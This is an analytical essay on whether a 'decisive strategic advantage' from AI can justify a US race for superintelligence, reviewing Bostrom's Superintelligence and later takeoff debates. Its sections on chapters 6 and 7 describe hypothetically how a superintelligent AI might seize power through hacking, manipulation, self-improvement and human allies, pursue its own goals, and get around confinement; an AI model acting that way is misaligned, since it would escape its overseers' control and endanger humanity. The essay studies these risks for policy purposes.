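# Decisive strategic advantage as a premise of US national-security AI strategy

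## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what the claim requires

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might follow if one project were first to build machines far more intelligent than people. Since 2024 the idea has figured in arguments about US AI policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over countries without it, and that the United States therefore had to win. The top recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, was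 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI (The Washington Times, 2024).

Racing for AI dominance makes sense only if the winner really would dominate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes such a race, notes that a nation pursuing one is probably aiming for a decisive strategic advantage. The blogger Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds the same idea implicit in much AI policy work that never names it. The claim needs to be defined before anyone can judge whether it has been shown to be true, because writers use similar words for claims of very different strength.

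### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The Commission's definition, as printed in The Washington Times, covers all cognitive domains and requires AGI to outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence, which lies further off, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

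The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for strategy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another state had led in developing it. They analyse superintelligence instead because it makes the clearest case for a decisive advantage. The Commission, however, named AGI as the goal of the race.

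Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do the same. If takeoff lasts days, the first project finishes before a rival one month behind has begun, but if it lasts many years, several projects can go through it at the same time. The labels "fast" and "slow" are unreliable. Pimpale calls a takeoff of months to years slow, while Bostrom kept that word for decades or longer and treated months to years as a middle case.

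*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder might use this capacity to create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. It could arise without a technological lead, but Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology was a plausible route to one, because the leader could use its superiority to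 stop others from catching up.

Whether a capability gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world in which the holder acts. The EA Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, since the holder may also have to be safe from attack, both now and in the future.

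Pimpale proposes a definition that is easier to test against a scenario. An actor has the advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. Bostrom separated having the advantage from using it, so the condition about will is new. It matters for democracies because no elected government could plausibly consider some options that might suit a terrorist group, such as a bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few.

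### Three claims of different strength

The most modest claim is that a lead in AI is useful, because a country with better AI may grow faster and have better intelligence and weapons. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the dominant view in US politics was that the country should preserve a general technological advantage over China. They argued that pursuing this advantage need not involve a race to superintelligence. A country that falls behind in one technology can often make up for it in another. Aschenbrenner accepts this for hypersonic missiles and stealth but denies it for superintelligence.

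Military superiority is a larger claim. A state with it could win most wars and coerce most opponents, but nuclear-armed rivals could still destroy its cities. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of advantage "subnuclear dominance." They imagine it coming from weapons such as next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

A decisive strategic advantage requires more than either. Its core is a decisive military advantage, the ability to defeat any rival, including nuclear powers, without unacceptable loss. The "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is close to this because it overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. To dominate in Bostrom's sense, the holder must also keep its advantage by preventing defeated rivals from rebuilding and everyone else from catching up.

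These claims are easy to confuse. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, alongside Aschenbrenner when they describe the assumption of a decisive military advantage. But the phrases they quote from him, "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", could also describe a world in which rivals keep their nuclear arsenals, as Moscow did in 1991. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is compatible with all three claims.

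A useful lead in AI is a good reason to invest in research, recruit scientists and protect secrets. Only something close to a decisive strategic advantage could justify treating second place as intolerable, or running a serious risk of war or of losing control of the technology to come first.

### Why nuclear weapons make the claim so demanding

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that an attacked state will retaliate and the attacker will lose more than it gains, even if it wins the war. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk the destruction of a major American city.

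The threat is credible only if the victim has a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. States secure this capability with forces that an enemy cannot easily find or destroy, such as submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize highly survivable systems of this sort to remove the incentive to strike first.

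Strategists classify nuclear strikes by their targets. A countervalue strike hits cities, food supplies and industry, and is the usual threat of retaliation. A counterforce strike hits the opponent's weapons and the forces that support them, and a decapitation strike hits its leaders and their means of command. Pimpale identifies three assumptions behind mutual assured destruction, in which each side can ruin the other no matter who strikes first: leaders remain able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage is of a kind the attacker cares about. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has to break at least one of these assumptions. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible ways to do so, including sensors that reveal submarines, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever the victim fires back.

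This standard is hard to meet because the defender needs only a few warheads to get through, while the attacker must be confident in advance that almost none will and cannot rehearse the attack. Even a weapon that destroyed nine-tenths of a large arsenal might leave deterrence in place. The amount of damage a government would consider unacceptable also varies with its situation. A government that expected permanent subjection if it waited might accept more damage than one in an ordinary dispute.

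### The six links

Six things must hold for a state to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI.

- *Speed.* AI must improve fast enough for a head start to become a large gap in capability. For example, AI systems take over AI research and go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months. Katzke and Futerman treat a rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability as a condition of the whole argument, because with gradual gains other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity.
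- *Lead.* The first project must stay ahead of the second for long enough. For example, an American laboratory reaches superintelligence a year before any Chinese one, and nobody steals its model. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's guide, argued that new technologies usually spread through the world, so that anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI has to explain why AI is unusual.
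- *Conversion.* The state must turn AI capability into fielded military power before its lead runs out. For example, an AI designs a better submarine detector, and the navy has thousands of them at sea before the rival has a comparable AI. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production, and Pimpale adds that a novel weapon may need slow physical experiments and then fail in the field.
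- *Disarmament.* The new power must prevent unacceptable retaliation. For example, the navy tracks every enemy submarine at once and missile defences stop the few missiles that get away. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.
- *Non-interference.* Rivals must fail to stop the project before it pays off. For example, China learns what is under way but does not sabotage or bomb the data centres in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for dominance.
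- *Control.* The state must hold the power, and not the AI or a company. For example, the finished system follows the government's orders even where the firm that trained it would prefer otherwise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, which may make the strategy fundamentally flawed.

Because all six links must hold, doubts about them compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. A one-in-four chance that a rival could dominate the world would still alarm any government, so the case for a race doesn't require certainty about any link, but it does require some reason to think that none of the six chances is tiny.

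The links also affect one another. A very fast takeoff makes a given lead more valuable and leaves rivals less time to interfere. It might also make conversion easier. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could be enough for a decisive advantage even before broad deployment, for instance by hacking that shuts down an opponent's military. But Katzke and Futerman observe that a decisive advantage depends on extremely rapid growth in capability, which is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. And the more likely a project seems to disarm a rival, the more reason that rival has to attack the project first.

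### How a text can support a link

Writers who rely on the premise support it in different ways, and five grades separate them. The table applies each to the disarmament link.

| Grade | What the writer does | What this looks like for disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Argued with reasons | Gives a mechanism or evidence | Explains how sensors would find submarines and why decoys would not save them |
| Illustrated by analogy | Points to an earlier case | Recalls a war in which better technology crushed a larger army |
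| Asserted | States the link without support | Declares that superintelligence would neutralise any arsenal |
| Granted for the sake of argument | Accepts the link to see what follows | Supposes that the arsenal would fail and asks what its owner would do beforehand |
| Attributed to what rivals believe | Relies only on a rival's expectations | Holds that Beijing may fear for its deterrent and act on that fear, sound or not |

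The grades measure the support given for a claim, so a bare assertion can still turn out to be true, and an argument with reasons can still be a bad one. Analogies need particular care, because the factors that produced the earlier outcome may be missing from the new case. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one reader offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, in which a few hundred men with superior technology defeated empires of millions. Others replied that epidemic disease and large numbers of local allies had also helped the Spaniards.

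A claim about what rivals believe can support an argument about crises without supporting one for racing. Rendall and colleagues note that fears of a disarming strike might make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified. That is a reason to worry about a race, regardless of who is right about submarines, but not a reason to expect the winner to dominate.

The same text may earn different grades on different links. A writer might give detailed reasons for speed, offer a single historical war in support of conversion, and take control for granted. A text may also rely on citations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, uses quotations from Aschenbrenner and from Hendrycks and colleagues to support the claim that powerful AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage. Such a citation supports the claim only as well as the cited passage does, so we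 begin with the book that gave the advantage its name.

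## Bostrom's argument in Superintelligence (2014)

Three of the fifteen chapters in *Superintelligence* deal directly with decisive strategic advantage. In chapter 4 Bostrom asks how quickly a machine might pass from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. In chapter 5 he asks whether the first project to reach superintelligence would be far ahead of all others, and in chapter 6 he asks what a superintelligent machine could do with its abilities. Most of the later chapters concern what goals such a machine would have and how its makers could keep it safe. Page numbers for chapters 4 to 6 refer to the 2014 edition.

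### Good's explosion and Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's argument starts from an idea of the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

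Bostrom (2014) quotes Good's passage in *Superintelligence* and adds that the train of progress "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" (p. 5 of the 2016 paperback). The passage compares machines with people. It doesn't include a second project, a rival state or an estimate of how long the explosion would take, and an argument about who ends up in charge needs all three.

Bostrom had already discussed the politics of a decisive lead in his 2005 essay on the singleton, where he treated such a lead mainly as a danger. Among the outcomes he thought a good singleton could prevent was a state, an elite or an individual gaining a "decisive technological advantage" and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. But he warned that if a singleton goes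 bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because no better-run neighbour remains to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants. He also warned of the harm and risks if one nation tried to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power, a situation close to a national race for AI dominance.

### How fast a takeoff might be

Chapter 4 rests on a simple relation (p. 65), which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, her 2014 guide to the chapter:

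*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Human researchers supply it at first, and the system may supply more of it later. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. It is high when a lot of effort produces a small gain.

The relation shows what a fast takeoff would require, but because it is true by definition, it cannot show that one will happen. If researchers apply constant effort to a problem of constant difficulty, intelligence grows linearly. Suppose instead that the system does the research itself, so that optimization power equals *cI*, where *I* is the system's intelligence and *c* is a constant. With constant recalcitrance *R*, intelligence then grows at the rate (*c/R*)*I*, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of (*R/c*) ln 2. If recalcitrance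 falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change after a machine reaches human level.

Bostrom compares the recalcitrance of AI with that of other ways of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement takes effect only after children grow up. A vast amount of effort goes into improving organizations, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He finds AI harder to judge, but gives several reasons why its recalcitrance might be low. Researchers might have everything in place except one key insight. A machine that could read might absorb the contents of the internet very quickly.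 And a project short of computing power could buy more, perhaps increasing its scale by orders of magnitude.

Bostrom also thinks people could misjudge how close a machine is to overtaking them. Following the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he suggests that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence (p. 70). A system that seemed stupid for years might therefore cross the whole human range quickly.

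Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two stages. First, human-level AI would attract interest and money, which would add human effort. The system would then reach what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which most of its further improvement comes from its own work. After that, each gain in intelligence would increase the effort available for the next one.

Bostrom concludes that the takeoff would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months to years), though he cannot rule out a slow takeoff of decades or centuries (p. 77).

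### How a head start becomes a decisive advantage

In chapter 5, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between competitors. He found that the leading project in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next (p. 79). The American lead on the atomic bomb was near the top of that range. The monopoly lasted a little over 49 months, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

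The last two columns of the table give the leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's when the leader completes its takeoff. For illustration, both columns assume that the projects follow the same path six months apart, a lag within Bostrom's range, and that a takeoff multiplies a system's capability by 1,000. The second-to-last column assumes steady exponential growth. The last assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, which makes growth faster than exponential.

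| Length of takeoff | Where the rival stands when the leader finishes | Leader's multiple, exponential growth | Leader's multiple, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Five months from starting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One year | Halfway through its own takeoff | About 32 | About 500 |
| Thirty years | Six months from finishing | About 1.12 | About 18 |

If the takeoff takes four weeks, the leader has a superintelligence for months while the rival still has a human-level system. If it takes one year, the rival is six months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes, but may still be far behind. Bostrom writes on page 82 that if the takeoff accelerates, a project that began just after the leader could still be far inferior when the leader finishes.

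In the thirty-year case, a six-month lead puts the leader 12 per cent ahead under exponential growth, which would hardly worry a great power. Under the faster pattern, most of the growth comes at the end, so the same lead is worth a good deal even after decades of near parity. The pace of growth near the end therefore matters more than the total length of the takeoff, a point that figures in later debates over slow takeoff, including AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. These multiples do not measure military strength.

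The lag can change during the race. Grace lists the factors that Bostrom considers: how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or expropriate its winnings, whether staying ahead becomes easier after a certain point, and whether AI helps a project keep its members loyal (pp. 78–79). She also raises the difficulty that, before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. A gap would then have to open mostly after the crossover.

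Spying could close the gap between the leader and its rivals again. A reader posting as Larks asked why a government that could watch a rival's work closely would need months to catch up, when it might copy the code and run it at once. Another reader, Daniel Filan, answered that the government might take some time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the stolen code might suit different computers. These obstacles explain a delay of weeks or months, which would protect a leader whose takeoff was about to finish but would do little for one that had years to go.

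### Who would run the project and who could stop it

Bostrom did not assume a state would win. He thought an AI project might be small, while most other routes to superintelligence would require a very large one (p. 83). If scientists had published most of the necessary insights, a small team might put them together and add the missing piece. He also distinguished the people who do the work from the people who control it (pp. 83–84). The Manhattan Project employed many people, very few of whom had any say over how the government used the bomb.

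A government that saw an intelligence explosion coming would have strong reasons to watch the people involved and perhaps to take over their work (p. 84). Large projects would be easy to find, since they hire well-known experts and spend a lot of money. A small project designed to be secret from the outset would be much harder to find. The authorities might also fail to see what was happening, particularly if firms and academics disputed the idea that their research was dangerous (p. 85).

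Larks concluded from this part of the chapter that governments can nationalize the most successful projects more easily than they can ban all projects, because small ones escape detection. Governments may therefore prefer to stay ahead of hidden competitors with projects of their own, which feeds an arms race.

International collaboration would remove the need to race, but Bostrom saw that members might defect. A country that leaves a shared nuclear programme must build reactors and obtain fissile material before it has a bomb, whereas one that leaves a shared AI programme might, as Larks put it, need only to steal some thumb drives. Bostrom still favoured collaboration. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, quotes Bostrom's "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" (p. 254).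 Brundage agreed with the principle but thought the practical proposals thin. Bostrom did not explain, for example, how competing companies could be brought to invest in one another.

### The nuclear monopoly and the step to a singleton

The obvious precedent for the step from advantage to singleton is the American nuclear monopoly. For four years the United States had a weapon no rival could match, but it did not take over the world.

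*Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's article in Dialogue Review, draws heavily on chapter 5 and describes two courses that were open to Washington. One was to build up its arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike and, if necessary, carry it out to destroy the Soviet capacity to develop a bomb. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported preventive war at times, and so did John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory. The other course was to use its nuclear monopoly to bring about a world government that alone possessed nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a mild version of this, would have put nuclear weapons under an international agency and stopped permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing penalties. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could easily outvote him.

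Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent agent might not show the restraint that the United States did (pp. 87–89). His first reason is that it might be more willing to take risks. Few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk their whole territory to enlarge it by a tenth, but an AI might have goals that make such gambles worthwhile.

Human groups also have trouble holding together. If 60 per cent of a population combines to dominate the other 40 per cent, each member of the winning coalition has to fear that a faction within it will turn on the rest. An AI that acts as a single agent does not face this risk because it has no coalition partners.

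Bombing some twenty Soviet cities would also have killed so many people that the American public might not have accepted it. A superintelligence might find a way to disarm everyone else without killing anyone.

The first two of these considerations do not apply to a government, which matters for US strategy. A president who controlled a superintelligence would still lead a cautious state full of factions, and his allies would still wonder what he might do to them afterwards. Only the point about cost applies, and it assumes there is a cheap and bloodless way to disarm rivals, which critics of the national-security version of the argument doubt.

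Participants in Grace's reading group also disagreed about whether the monopoly had been decisive. Joshua Fox thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly made more. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that it had good air defences by 1945, and that an attack might have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Another participant added that domination would have been very hard to keep. If these objections are right, the episode is weak evidence about restraint, since the United States may never have had the opportunity to dominate the world.

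In a later discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one contributor guessed that Washington held back because killing millions of people, except in self-defence, was politically unacceptable. On this view, whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on the values of the government that holds it.

Keeping a decisive strategic advantage may be easier than it seems, at least for a machine. One reader argued that the first superintelligence would have to hunt down every other AI that might survive anywhere in the world. Sebastian Hagen replied that it could let the others exist as long as it watched them and limited their power.

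### What a superintelligent machine could do

In chapter 6, Bostrom describes how a machine could take power. He starts from human history (p. 91). People dominate other animals because of slightly better mental faculties, which let them pass knowledge between generations, so a mind with much greater faculties should be extremely powerful. He then considers abilities that would matter strategically if a machine were far better at them than people are. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's discussion of the chapter, mentions several, including social manipulation, hacking, technology research and "intelligence amplification", the machine's ability to make itself smarter.

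The abilities can substitute for one another. A machine that was good at hacking could obtain money and, with moderate social skills, use it to hire researchers to improve the machine further. One participant thought intelligence amplification was much more important than the other abilities because it leads to all of them. Another objected to the comparison with animals, arguing that human success may come from specific abilities to store and communicate information, which would make it weaker evidence of what general intelligence can achieve.

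Human allies could make up for an AI's lack of physical force. Years after the group had argued over the Spanish conquests, Daniel Kokotajlo answered the objection that local rebels had done much of the fighting by saying that an AI would have such helpers too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took the AI's advice, and that the AI would somehow be in charge when the war ended.

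### What the argument was for

In this account, the AI is an agent with its own aims and may itself hold the decisive strategic advantage. Brundage summarizes chapter 5 as an argument that a single AI project might become able to achieve its goals worldwide, "whatever those goals might be". Bostrom takes up the question of goals in chapter 7, where he argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that machines with very different goals would still find it useful to acquire resources and protect themselves. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines these claims into one argument. A machine that can bring all resources under its control, and whose goals do not include human welfare, is likely to use those resources for something else, and humanity may not survive.

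Bostrom derives the control problem from this: how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. He considers limiting what the machine can do, for example by confining it, but expects that a superintelligence would find ways around the limits. He hopes instead to give it the right goals before it becomes powerful. The decisive strategic advantage makes this urgent because people could not correct a mistake in a machine that nobody can oppose. If several machines of similar strength existed, people might discover a mistake in one of them and use the others to contain it.

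An argument for a national race assumes that the state will be in command at the end, but Bostrom gave no assurance of that. He did not recommend that any country race for superintelligence, and he devoted part of a late chapter to the dangers of a race. He wanted society to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. His argument also depended on the speed of the takeoff. One project may gain a decisive advantage if the takeoff is fast or moderate, but several powers will probably coexist if it is slow, a possibility he gave its own chapter. A writer who cites *Superintelligence* for the conclusion that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate omits the condition about takeoff speed and substitutes a country for Bostrom's project.

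### Early objections

Most early critics disputed the speed of the takeoff. Grace broke the argument of chapter 4 into ten steps and said she did not think it held. The step she considered most controversial was that progress before the crossover will be explosive, or that the crossover is close. To show how far off a crossover can be, she imagined that Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The effect would be strong only if Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed. An AI that could carry out a whole research project would be much closer to meeting that condition than a search engine is, so although the example shows that useful tools need not produce an explosion, it does not show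 that AI will not.

She also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up research. Funding for renewable energy jumped around 1980, but the measures of technical progress she found responded surprisingly little, and some followed almost straight lines. She acknowledged that this was a quick look at one technology, but it counts against the idea that human-level AI would leap ahead merely because investors became excited about it.

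Another participant in the discussion questioned the sources of low recalcitrance, asking why a human-level machine that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Cheap hardware raises the same question, because a project would normally use easy gains as soon as they became available. A machine below some threshold might be unable to use these resources at all, but then the threshold would need explaining. Later practice supports the objection about reading, since developers train language models on a large share of the public internet from the beginning.

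Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, doubted that there was any one place where a project could improve intelligence. He saw intelligence as a collection of many good mental modules and said he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference. On that view, innovation comes from many sources, and one project could not outpace the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that growing complexity might create a barrier for both machines and people. Kevin Kelly argued that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes, an objection that applies to conversion as much as to research.

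Paul Christiano contributed to Grace's guide the most developed objection to the idea that one project would gain such a lead. He expected AI to spread like other technologies. An invention is worth more when more people use it, so a small group usually sells or leases what it has. Even in war, he argued, coalitions share technology until only a handful of factions remain. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

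A participant, diegocaleiro, replied that the team need not outproduce everyone. It might need only to defeat the world's major armies, or it might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft works only for a group that is better at it than everyone else. He thought others were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets by force than the firm was to rob the world successfully. But he allowed that if a resource such as AI research capacity suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise.

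This objection is much weaker when the leader is a great power. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output needs only to triple its output to match all the others combined. Grace made a related point about the nuclear monopoly, that the United States could perhaps have dominated the world because it was already a large part of it, while a small group could not have done so. The national version of the claim therefore needs a smaller jump than Bostrom's. However, other governments would be watching a national project from the start, which a hidden team might avoid.

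### How well the book supports each link

| Link | Grade | Basis in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Argued with reasons | The takeoff relation, sources of low recalcitrance and the crossover |
| Lead | Argued with reasons, with help from analogy | Takeoff length set against gaps in past technology races |
| Conversion | Illustrated by analogy | Human dominance over other animals, then a list of strategic abilities |
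| Disarmament | Asserted | Superior capability taken to be enough |
| Non-interference | Argued with reasons, on both sides | Small projects may stay hidden, but governments may find and seize large ones |
| Control | Argued with reasons, against | Loss of control as the likely default |

The book's arguments are strongest on speed and lead, but even there the support is qualitative. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much optimization power will grow or where the crossover lies, and Grace complained that without such figures the case could not distinguish AI from other technologies.

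Bostrom says least about the two steps that matter most to a military planner: converting a technological lead into military capability and disarming the rival. His machine acts on its own through persuasion, hacking and invention, so he did not need to explain how a navy would deploy new sensors before its rival caught up. In his nuclear precedent, the rival had no bomb. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated against American cities in 1946, but Russia and China can now, so an advantage that would have been sufficient then might fall far short today.

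When writing about non-interference, Bostrom focused mainly on what governments would do about projects they discovered. In the reading group's discussion, a participant called Liso suggested that a state might stop a dangerous project with an attack like Operation Opera, Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

Bostrom differs most clearly from those who later used his term "decisive strategic advantage" to argue for a race in his view of whether the winner could control the AI it built. He gave detailed reasons for thinking it would fail, and a government that relies on his argument for the value of winning has to answer those reasons too.

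## Revisions by AI researchers and the first US policy uses, 2014 to 2023

Bostrom expected a single project to win only if the takeoff was fast or moderate. Over the next decade AI researchers argued mostly about that condition, and several concluded that the first project to build superintelligence would have close rivals. US officials began to write about AI strategy in the same years. They wanted the United States to lead, but their main policy texts did not claim that the leader could dominate the world.

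### Slow takeoff and the missing frontrunner

Robin Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, tried to identify what someone must assume to expect a single winner. In the scenario he described, a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale finds a big improvement in the design of its AI, which helps it find several more, while everyone else improves much less. Within hours or months, its system is better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing. Hanson pointed out that expecting this outcome requires believing that one team can outpace all the others, which have AI of their own. It isn't enough to believe that machines will be very smart, that this will happen soon, or that a world full of them will grow very fast.

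Hanson thought this unlikely. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book that lists fifteen reasons. He repeated his earlier point that overall design matters little, and argued that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms. He compared brains to cities and economies, where many good details matter more than the overall plan. He also argued that humans probably overtook other primates by sharing culture, which would not have required a much better brain. If he is right, no single discovery could put one team far ahead. But one of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cited supported his claims less strongly than his wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

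Paul Christiano revisited some of these arguments in 2018 and added his own. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he then replaced Hanson as the leading defender of gradual change. AI Impacts records that he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the recent rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

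In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argues that weaker AI systems should transform the world before anyone builds the strongest, because a worse version of something is easier to build and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. He thinks even one of those weaker systems would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018, but that it would not do so in practice because other people would have similar systems by then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe how this might happen if commercial developers licensed copies of their AI and competitors had time to catch up. They expect the result to resemble the existing balance of power.

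Christiano thought the historical record supported his argument, but he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. This makes his argument harder to apply to military power, where nuclear weapons are the most important case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated Hanson on the subject since 2008, disputed the second premise in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology often has far less than 10 per cent of its effect. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but have built nothing like a nuclear plant. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science, whereas engineers will try to make every version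 of an AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and bureaucracy could keep useful systems from changing the economy much, so output might grow at an ordinary pace until an AI appeared that could bypass those barriers.

Yudkowsky's examples don't show that AI will have sudden effects, but they do show that steady technical progress can. For example, deterrence survives if a sensor network can find half of a rival's submarines, but it might end if a modest improvement lets the network find nearly all of them. If both sides are improving their sensors gradually, however, the rival has warning and can build quieter submarines or more of them.

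Christiano's "slow" takeoff would last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate, so even on Bostrom's account one project might well gain a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff of that length would prevent this only if ideas, chips and finished systems also spread faster than the leader pulled away.

### Kokotajlo's argument from hoarded ideas

In an essay that AI Impacts published in September 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

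He began with military history, comparing countries across time with the rating system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about nine games in ten. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least that margin over the whole world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. A thirty-year lead would thus have been enough to conquer the world, although no country ever had one. If progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

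Kokotajlo then explained how a project could keep such a lead without being more inventive than everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use all published ideas and its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has more to work with than any rival, even though its rivals together discover far more. He did not expect leaks and espionage to speed up as much as research, because people would still do much of the spying and work in the same kinds of institution. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Investors or a parent company could support the project while it kept its discoveries off the market.

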